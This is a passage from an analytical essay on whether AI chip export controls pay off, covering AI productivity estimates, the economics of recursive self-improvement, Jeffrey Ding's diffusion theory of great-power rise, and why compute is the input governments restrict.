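The share worth automating affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Setting it at 50 per cent gives a combined gain of 6.4 per cent over ten years, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. That is nine times Acemoglu's figure but still far below Amodei's.

Even 6.4 per cent is probably too high. The additional tasks that count as exposed are likely to be harder, and AI saves less on harder tasks. Merali's tasks took 26 minutes on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts productivity gains at 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces, a range that includes Acemoglu's 27 per cent.

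Merali nevertheless uses Acemoglu's formula to estimate a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years, partly by assuming that models keep improving. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8 per cent, and extending that trend for five years gives a 175 per cent rise in output per hour. But the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. A 175 per cent rise in output per hour saves 64 per cent of the time, and using that figure gives a gain of 7.2 per cent. Merali also assumed that all exposed tasks were worth automating. Using Acemoglu's estimate of 23 per cent instead reduces the gain to 1.7 per cent.

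In the same experiment, the strongest models working alone earned average grades of 5 to 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks. People using those models earned about 4.3, no better than people using weak ones, apparently because they made good drafts worse.

Anthropic's estimates are higher because they start from what its customers do. Anthropic (2026) had its model Claude estimate how long tasks in conversations from November 2025 would have taken without AI. The estimated speed-ups averaged 9 to 12 times. The Decoder reports that the company lowered its earlier estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. The new figure was between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for Claude's failures, and lower still after allowing for parts of a job that AI cannot speed up.

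*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) attributes the whole difference between Anthropic's and Acemoglu's results to the gain per task, but Anthropic also left out the 23 per cent filter, which changes the result by a factor of more than four. Adhikari's doubts about the speed-ups are better founded, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well and the speed-ups were based on Claude's own estimates of its usefulness.

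### Why the gains come late

The largest gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came long after their invention. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam's largest contribution to British productivity growth came after 1850. Electric motors did not supply half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, nearly forty years after the first power stations opened. Computers took less time, though in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessors, and then faded. Ben-Ishai and colleagues report that US productivity growth fell from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before the financial crisis to 0.5 per cent in the decade before the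 pandemic.

The delays had similar causes. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. Larger gains required a new layout and often a new building, and the old building was usually still usable. Firms that adopt AI need fewer new buildings, and anyone with an internet connection can try it, so it may spread faster. But firms still have to change who does what, how they check the work and who is liable for mistakes.

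*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, attributes part of the delay to measurement error. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around AI, and output falls to 90. Official productivity falls by 10 per cent, because statisticians mostly do not count new procedures, cleaned-up data or trained staff as output. When the ten workers return, the new procedures allow the firm to make 110 units. Official productivity then rises by 22 per cent from its low point, but part of that rise is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

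Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while hidden investment is growing quickly and too high later, when the firm is using what it built. On a graph, the path is J-shaped. Counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures by the end of 2017.

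The J-curve can explain weak early productivity figures, but it is a poor reason to expect a boom, because wasted investment also lowers productivity at first.

### The productivity figures for 2025 and 2026

Brynjolfsson thinks the upturn has begun. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US labour productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just lowered its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but the economy had kept growing, so output per worker must have risen faster than economists had thought. Brynjolfsson called this the start of a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

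The revision removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of some 159 million, which adds only a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Most of the good result therefore came from strong output, for which AI is one explanation among several. Building data centres, for example, adds to output whether or not anyone uses the AI productively. Labour productivity can also rise because workers get more equipment, with no change in total factor productivity. One good year is also not enough to establish a trend.

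Evidence from firms points to small effects so far. Bloom and his co-authors surveyed thousands of executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average, according to the Princeton summary. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. The expected productivity gain of about half a point a year is close to the 0.6 points from the updated calculation, though executives have no special ability to forecast technology.

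Danish records are consistent with this. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that chatbots had small effects on workers' earnings and hours. In August 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and that employment in customer service had barely changed. But most of this evidence concerns chatbots. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks it is too early for the effects of coding agents to appear in the figures.

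### If AI does the research

All these estimates treat AI as a tool for existing work. Much larger forecasts, including those of explosive growth, usually assume that AI also does research. Human research is limited because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so keeping up the pace takes ever more researchers. If AI systems do the research, better technology can supply better researchers, and growth may speed up without any increase in population.

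The feedback would probably be strongest in AI research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stayed fixed. Their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same performance with half the training compute.
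- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on that score.

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at 6.5, so doubling efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. The condition then requires *e* to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

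With these numbers, after efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep up the pace, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. At the threshold, the 4.5 points that come with the doubling provide exactly that increase in effort. Below the threshold, each doubling takes longer than the last unless people add researchers or compute.

The best available estimate of *e* is 0.09. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments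 to run. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points may add more.

The conclusion also depends heavily on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted. If that is right and research effort still tripled, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and the estimate of 9 per cent exceeds it. The calculation therefore does not rule out that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, although Cunningham and colleagues think it has not.

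AI progress could accelerate without accelerating economic growth. AI might improve very quickly at writing code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

The main objection to explosive growth is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI made nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish in a tenth of the time, and any further speedup would have to come from the remaining tenth. Some steps can also improve only so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Even AI research, which avoids the laboratory work and trials that slow other sciences, needs power stations and data centres. Local opposition led to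 the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model that answers part of this objection, because explosive growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also bases its conditions on the speed of automation, which researchers can observe now, whereas earlier work assumed that AI had taken over all AI research.

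The bottleneck most relevant to chip controls is compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour could replace this compute. In their main model it could, so limited compute would not necessarily stop AI research from accelerating. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace compute. The question remains open because the two models produced opposite results from the same data.

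If labour cannot replace compute, explosive growth is less likely, but chips matter more, because a country with few chips could not make up for the shortage with clever automated researchers. The strongest objection to the largest growth forecasts is therefore also an argument that withholding chips would be effective.

Direct evidence of AI doing AI research is growing. Anthropic compared its models' choices at decision points in research with those of human researchers. In April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies have little reason to use scarce compute this way unless it helps. But technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own productivity gains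 at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. AI companies' own tests have also found models weak at complex debugging.

### What a two-year delay is worth

If chip controls delay a rival's use of AI by two years, and AI adds a steady amount to growth, the rival's output is lower by two years' worth of those gains for as long as the lag lasts. Using Acemoglu's figures, the loss is 0.13 per cent of output, or about $26 billion a year in a $20 trillion economy, roughly the size of China's. With the updated inputs, it is about 1.2 per cent, or $250 billion a year.

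The rival's true loss would probably be smaller if gains are slow and broad, because its firms can reorganise their work around older models while they wait for newer ones. A rival that is good at spreading AI through its economy could lose almost nothing, unless it also lacks the chips to run its models for everyone who wants them.

Fast gains make the delay much more valuable. With growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, a two-year delay would let the leading economy expand by 21 to 44 per cent before the rival's boom began. If the gains are concentrated at the frontier, national output may hardly change at first, but the gap between the best models would be wide. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold in two years. If AI progress becomes self-sustaining, the gap grows further, because the leader's better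 models also do its research.

The value of a delay depends on when it occurs. A two-year delay that ends before AI progress accelerates is worth little more than estimates of slow gains suggest, and no government can know in advance when that acceleration will come.

| If gains are | What AI adds | What a two-year delay costs the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and broad, with Acemoglu's inputs | 0.07 percentage points of growth a year | About 0.1% of output while the lag lasts |
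| Slow and broad, with updated inputs | 0.6 percentage points of growth a year | About 1.2% of output, less if older models are good enough |
| Fast and concentrated at the frontier | Little output at first, but rapid progress in software, mathematics and AI research | Models limited to tasks about one-eleventh as long, with a widening gap if progress becomes self-sustaining |
| Fast and economy-wide | Growth of 10–20% a year | The leader's economy grows by 21–44% before the rival's boom begins |

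## Judging whether a lead in AI becomes national power

A rival can lose 1 per cent of its output without losing any influence. The case for chip controls therefore also depends on the second premise, that a lead in AI becomes economic and military power. Political scientists have two main accounts of how a lead in a technology becomes national power.

On the older account, a state gains power by dominating a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry, before anyone else. Its companies earn monopoly profits, which pay for more research and help keep competitors out, and its economy pulls ahead. The standard example is Germany, whose chemical industry led the world in the late nineteenth century. Applied to AI, this account implies that the country whose companies build the best models and chips has the advantage.

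Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power as they spread through the economy, which takes decades. In his account, the state that gains most has enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to every industry, whether or not it made the original breakthrough. Higher productivity then makes it the leading economy, and it can turn that wealth into military strength.

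*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the same question, compares the two accounts on timing, the stage at which a country gets ahead, and how widely growth spreads. The table adds the institutions each account favours.

| | Leading-sector account | Diffusion account |
|---|---|---|
| When growth comes | Early, while the industry is new | After decades |
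| How a country gets ahead | It invents first and keeps a monopoly | It spreads the technology more widely than its rivals |
| Where growth appears | In a few industries, with some spillovers | Across most of the economy |
| What helps most | Elite scientists, research spending, guarded secrets | Schools and universities that train many engineers |

### Britain, Germany and Japan

Ding credits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy, rather than to cotton textiles, the most conspicuous new industry. Britain had famous inventors such as James Watt, but Ding told Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that its advantage over France and the Netherlands was the higher average skill of its machinists and early mechanical engineers. Many had learned at evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.

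This case does little to show which of the two accounts is right, because Britain led in both cotton and machinery. Ding therefore has to rely on the pattern of growth. He finds that growth came later, and in more industries, than cotton profits would explain.

The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a better test. Germany had the stronger chemical industry and the more celebrated scientists, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacture, which means making parts so uniform that any one fits any copy of the product. Better machine tools helped American firms apply the method to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Universities across the country, many founded with federal land grants, trained the mechanical engineers who spread it.

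Japan is Ding's example of a rise that stopped. In the 1980s its companies were taking over markets in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and one poll found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Japan reached about 90 per cent of the US level of total factor productivity and then stalled in the 1990s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation, which is that American firms put computers to use more widely because the United States had many more software engineers and computer scientists. Japan had concentrated its training in a few strong universities and admitted few foreign engineers.

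The Japanese case is strong evidence against the leading-sector account, which implied that Japan would overtake the United States. Whether it supports the diffusion account is less clear. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation. American companies also dominated microprocessors and operating systems, so a defender of the leading-sector account could say that the United States won because it held the more profitable leading sectors. Ding discusses this explanation in his thesis under the name "Wintelism", after Windows and Intel.

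Ding's choice of technologies raises another doubt. The shortest lists of general-purpose technologies contain steam, electricity and information technology, but his explanations for Britain and the United States depend on iron machinery and interchangeable parts. His reason is that steam and electricity raised productivity too late to explain either country's rise. Still, a researcher who knows which country won has some freedom to pick the technology that fits the outcome.

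Ding also used a statistical test to see whether the pattern held beyond the great powers. In a larger group of countries, he found that those with more capacity to train software engineers had adopted computers more widely. In the *Asia Policy* roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the book's combination of case studies and statistics as a strength. But the test covers only the link between skills and diffusion. The claim that diffusion then makes a state powerful rests on the three case studies. Causation could also run partly the other way, if universities trained more software engineers because firms were already buying computers.

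Ding claims less than some of his readers do. He told a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025) that the book does not try to explain everything about Britain's rise. It is about how technology helped Britain to lead, if technology was the driving force. The second premise holds only if technology was the driving force, and the book assumes that it was.

### The reviewers' objections

In the roundtable, David Kang argues that Japan was too small to match the size of the American economy. It had roughly half the population of the United States, so it would have needed twice the American income per head. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of the American income per head.

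Ding replies that power depends on an economy's efficiency as well as its size, and cites work by the political scientist Michael Beckley that combines total output with output per head. If the two are multiplied, China would match the United States when its income per head reached half the American level, which would make its economy twice as large. Ding adds that China's total output is about 65 per cent of the American figure, while Japan's reached 71 per cent in the 1990s. The figure for Japan is probably too high. Ding puts Japan's output per head at 85 per cent of the US level at its peak, which with half the population gives a total of about 43 per cent, so the higher figure seems to reflect a strong yen.

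Kang's point weakens the Japanese case but does not refute it. A small population explains why Japan did not become the largest economy, but not why its productivity stopped catching up. Kang also cites a figure in Ding's own book, that 78 per cent of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 came from total factor productivity. This is hard to reconcile with the view that China is bad at spreading technology, although the figure probably includes the gain from moving farm workers into factories.

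Daniel Drezner thinks Ding's theory is of little use to governments, because nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread, and because the gains arrive long after the politicians who prepared for them have left office. He also finds the book "devoid of politics", since Ding writes little about who loses when a technology spreads and how they resist. Ding answers that researchers can identify candidates early from patents. This is optimistic, because patent measures do a poor job of separating AI from other candidates. He argues more convincingly that governments can use the theory to learn what to avoid. He thinks the United States is well placed to lead in the diffusion of AI, but that American officials worry too much about leaks of frontier technology and too little about keeping Chinese students, who add to the supply of American engineers.

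Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the objection most relevant to chips. They point out that Ding concentrates on institutions inside each country, and ask whether dependence on foreign technology could create bottlenecks. China's dependence on foreign AI chips is one example. Ding's history offers little guidance on it because only the first of his three cases involved anything like chip controls. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but emigrants and smugglers took the techniques abroad anyway.

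### Electricity and armed forces

Economic strength is one route to military power, but armies and navies also use new technologies directly. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the diffusion account to militaries, using electricity as its case study.

Electricity had many military uses, most of them undramatic. French troops used searchlights against the Prussian army besieging Paris, and the telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly. Electrical instruments allowed one officer to aim and fire all of a battleship's heavy guns together, and about half of the British battle fleet had such a system by 1914. In the First World War, British listeners tracked German ships by their radio signals, which one historian of naval warfare considered the most important factor in the defeat of the German submarines.

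Few people at the time foresaw any of this. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, predicted many uses of electricity correctly but wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Adoption was slow even where the equipment existed. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw that orders from shore would reduce their authority at sea. Radar used principles that Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated in 1888 but became important only in the Second World War.

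Electricity also helped factories produce more weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war began in 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute much of this kind of growth to cheap electric power, but war orders and new factories would have raised output a good deal even without it. The comparative study of five countries that found no general productivity gain from electricity also conflicts with their argument. They reply that it measured only how much electricity manufacturers used, and that later research based on patents did find a general gain. In their account, German factories adopted electric power about as fast as American ones but remained less productive because they integrated it less efficiently, which suggests that use alone is a poor guide to productivity gains.

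Ding and Dafoe's most important claim is that a technology developed by private companies favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Drezner and Michael Horowitz had each suggested that such a technology spreads quickly between countries and narrows the military gap. Ding and Dafoe support their claim by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military trained scientists, sponsored research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. It was a pioneer in electric mines and radio jamming. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few electrical engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans listened to unencrypted Russian orders, won the battle and took about 100,000 prisoners.

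Russia was much poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference by itself. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a technology with few other uses, and find that Russia came much closer to matching Britain. The comparison helps, but general poverty would produce the same pattern as a weak electrical industry, because a poor country can concentrate its best people on a narrow technology but not on one that every unit needs.

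If AI follows electricity's timetable, Ding and Dafoe expect its largest military effects to take until around the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They allow that countries may now adopt technologies faster, and they were writing before ChatGPT. The date comes from an analogy with one earlier technology, so a policy should not depend on it.

### The claim of a decisive advantage

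Some writers expect AI to change the balance of power far more quickly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. They usually argue that self-sustaining AI progress could turn a lead of a few months into a very wide gap in ability. The leader could then have its systems design weapons, break into enemy networks and plan production, and use the results before its rival caught up.

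A sufficiently capable AI system could do engineers' work itself, and a company can copy it in minutes. This possibility challenges the diffusion account's central assumption, that skilled people are scarce and take a generation to train. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. If it does, the history of mechanics' institutes and computer science departments is a poor guide to how AI will spread.

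*Engines of Power* itself contains an example of a small group having a large and fast effect. In the First World War, British codebreakers read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war. Breaking into computer networks similarly needs no new factories and little change to the rest of the armed forces, so a better model could produce an advantage there within months.

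A fast effect may not last, however. The US Navy acquired what historians generally regard as the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful, and the United States alone had them from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A state with a decisive lead in AI would also face rivals that already have nuclear weapons, some of them hidden on submarines. To disarm such a rival, it would have to find nearly all those weapons or shoot down nearly all the missiles. Better software would help, but both tasks also need sensors and interceptors that take years to build and test.

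A quick decisive advantage is therefore possible, but it requires self-sustaining AI progress and then a way around these physical delays. A government might still reasonably pay to reduce a small chance of such a large loss. But its rival can reason the same way, and a state that expects to lose everything by coming second has more reason to steal the leader's models or attack its data centres than one that expects to catch up.

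### Sullivan's speech

American officials linked technology to power without choosing between these accounts. Sullivan's speech of 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, best explains their thinking. He called computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" across the whole field of technology. He expected about 80 per cent of the country's success to depend on 20 per cent of technologies, and called leadership in each of these families of technology "a national security imperative".

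Sullivan then announced a change in the purpose of export controls. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. He said this no longer suited the times. The country now needed the largest lead it could get, he said, because some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, were foundational.

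A country has good reason to want plenty of a foundational technology, but it does not follow that the country gains from widening its lead over others. That depends on how a lead becomes power, which Sullivan said little about in the speech. His one example of a control at work was Russia, which he said had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers in military equipment. Those controls were harming an army in the middle of a war, which is a narrower achievement than holding back a whole economy, and Russia went on fighting for years.

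Ding would agree with much of the rest of the speech. Sullivan wanted more investment in science and technology education and easier immigration for scientists and engineers. He also mentioned a possible national resource that would give any researcher access to advanced computing.

Sullivan also writes in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation" between civilian and military technology, so civilian breakthroughs pass directly into national security. Ding disputes this in a working paper summarised on Ding's web page *Research*. Ding measured how far the military and civilian sectors share research, technology, facilities and investment, and found China well behind the United States. Both may be partly right. The Chinese government can probably get chips to an army laboratory whenever it wants, as resellers did before 2022, while still being poor at spreading civilian technology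 through the armed forces.

### What this implies for chips

The leading-sector account only partly supports chip controls. On that account, power comes from the profits of the new industry, and a company earns no profit on chips it is barred from selling. A government that believed in leading sectors would try hardest to stop its rival from making competitive chips, and might be happy to sell it finished ones.

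Ding's account is usually used as an argument against the controls. If the spread of AI depends on engineers, denying chips to a country will do little if it has the engineers and is unnecessary if it lacks them. Reviewing Ding's book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no country can monopolise a general-purpose technology such as AI, so broad adoption matters more than exclusive control.

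But AI differs from many earlier technologies because every use of a model takes compute. When Schneider's co-host asked what would help AI to spread, Ding's answer included wider access to compute for universities and for small and medium-sized businesses. Ding and Dafoe note that Horowitz thought the cost of compute might mean only the wealthiest countries could afford the most advanced systems. So even a state that cannot monopolise AI might slow its spread in a rival's economy by limiting the rival's supply of chips.

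How much a shortage of chips could slow the spread of AI depends on how people use it. If 100 million workers each asked a model with one trillion weights for ten 1,000-token answers a day, the model would perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. At 40 per cent of peak speed, about 58,000 H100s could handle this if the requests arrived evenly, which is little more than half the size of xAI's cluster in Memphis. If each worker instead had an AI agent that processed a million tokens a day, the same workforce would need 5.8 million H100s, more than the 4.6 million mostly weaker processors that Harithas projected for the whole of China at the end of 2025.

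Chip controls could hardly stop the first kind of use, but they could seriously limit the second. Better design reduces the number of chips needed for both. A model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token needs a tenth as many chips as one that uses them all, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. A country short of chips can therefore expect to run today's models widely before long, while its rival runs better ones just as widely.

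The best available comparison of countries suggests that chips were not the main constraint on AI use in 2024. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a program trained to recognise AI-written code to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of the code from the United States, and between 12 and 24 per cent in each of China, Russia, India, France and Germany. French and German firms could buy any chip they wanted and were still in the same range as China, so something other than chips must explain much of the American lead.

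The study does not settle the matter for 2026, because many Chinese programmers do not use GitHub and the data end before coding agents, which use far more compute, became common. It also found that less experienced programmers used AI more, which is a small piece of evidence against Ding's emphasis on skills, although asking a model for code is much easier than reorganising a company around AI.

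Better evidence would come from finding out why some Chinese firms use little AI. If they mostly lack staff who can apply it, or see no use for it, denying them chips does them little harm. The controls are slowing diffusion if these firms have projects ready but cannot get enough computing capacity. A real shortage should make an hour on a comparable chip cost more in China than abroad and lead Chinese AI companies to ration their best models, so checking for these signs would help to distinguish the two cases.

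For military power, the most informative measure would be how long armed forces take to put a better model into regular use after its release. If they take a decade because commanders have to reorganise their units, a two-year lead in models gives little advantage in a war. If the delay falls to a few months, first in cyber-operations and then in planning and weapons design, the case for protecting even a short lead becomes much stronger.

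## Choosing which input to control

To restrict only the dangerous uses of AI, a government would first need a list of them. Nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose technology, because its users keep inventing new applications. Experts have also been poor at foreseeing military applications. Bradley Fiske, for example, dismissed radio in 1904. The uses also don't divide neatly into civilian and military. A bank's security staff and an intelligence service's hackers can both use a model that finds flaws in software, and they may give it the same instructions.

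Advocates of chip controls want to restrict what developers need to make and run AI, rather than what people do with it. The claim that AI is a general-purpose technology supports this policy because it gives a reason to care which countries have AI and a reason to doubt that rules on particular uses would work.

Sastry and colleagues add two practical reasons. A copy of a model can run on a few chips, so officials could not find every computer that ran one. A single small use could also do great harm, such as helping somebody design a dangerous virus. Governments already restrict inputs where the harm could be that severe. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemical weapons and their ingredients.

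Restricting an input affects every use of it, so hospitals go without chips along with the army. This is a serious drawback if the aim is only to deny AI to a rival's armed forces, but it hardly matters if the aim is to keep a lead over the rival's whole economy.

### Six possible inputs

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people, energy and compute. A trained model can also be an input, since other companies build products with it. Sastry and colleagues compare inputs by asking whether outsiders can detect them, whether a government can keep people from getting them, whether officials can measure them, and whether only a few suppliers make them. The table gives their ratings and adds a row for energy, which they did not rate.

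| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Energy (added) | High | Low | High | Low |

Compute is the best input to control, partly because frontier models need so many chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its data centre is hard to hide from satellites, though a government could build one underground. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once.

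Data and algorithms are worse inputs to control than hardware because they are easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Data may matter more than governments assumed when the chip controls began. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, suggests that better data explains much of the progress that people usually credit to algorithms. But developers now generate a lot of that data with other models, which makes it no easier to withhold.

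Officials cannot easily measure skill, and a free country can do little to stop its engineers from changing jobs or emigrating. Attracting engineers is easier than confining them, but the United States has been getting worse at it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

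Electricity meters reveal large data centres, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A more basic problem for export policy is that China generates its own electricity. Energy is therefore more useful for checking whether a country is keeping an agreement than for denying it AI.

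The four tests measure how easily a government could control an input, but not how much difference controlling it would make. The main evidence that compute makes a large difference comes from scaling laws.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into training a model and the model's performance. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. A common form of the law is

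*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵇ

- *L* is the loss.
- *C* is the number of operations used in training.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* and *b* are constants, which researchers estimate by training models of many sizes.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 for *E*, the minimum loss. Suppose that *b* is 0.15 and that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a loss of 2.1, which is 0.2 above the minimum. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that excess by about 0.71. The loss falls to 2.04 at 10²⁵ operations and 2.00 at 10²⁶, so halving the excess takes about a hundred times as much compute.

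Developers can therefore predict what a larger training run will achieve, but each further improvement costs several times more than the last. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. Chip performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published by IAPS, a research institute that supports the controls, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent. A developer in the example with a fifth of the compute and the same algorithms would have an excess loss 27 per cent higher. The formula cannot predict which tasks that developer's model would fail at. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on a particular task can jump suddenly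 as models grow, although part of the jump may come from scoring methods that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

The formula also covers only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. IAPS points out that developers need compute for the later stages too, and for experiments, generating data and serving customers. It cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. If researchers could easily replace chips, the company would probably divide its money differently.

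### From design to data centre

Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, according to IAPS, but it only designs them. Its position is easier to challenge than those of the companies that make the chips and the chipmaking machines. Google, Amazon and China's Huawei have designed their own AI chips.

Chip manufacturing depends on lithography, in which a machine uses light to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths produce finer patterns, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* explains that only EUV can economically mass-produce complex chips from the "5-nanometre" generation onwards (the name no longer describes a measurement). The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines,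 which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Lithography is therefore the hardest stage to replace. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls it China's most stubborn bottleneck. The leading Chinese supplier has only 4 per cent of the world market even in the older type of machine where its share is largest. TrendForce (2025) relays a Reuters report that China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, built partly with components from old ASML systems. By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had made no working chips. The government aimed for them by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic.

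Chinese manufacturers have learned to make more advanced chips without EUV. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) describes a phone processor from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, that the research firm TechInsights judged the most advanced yet made in the country.

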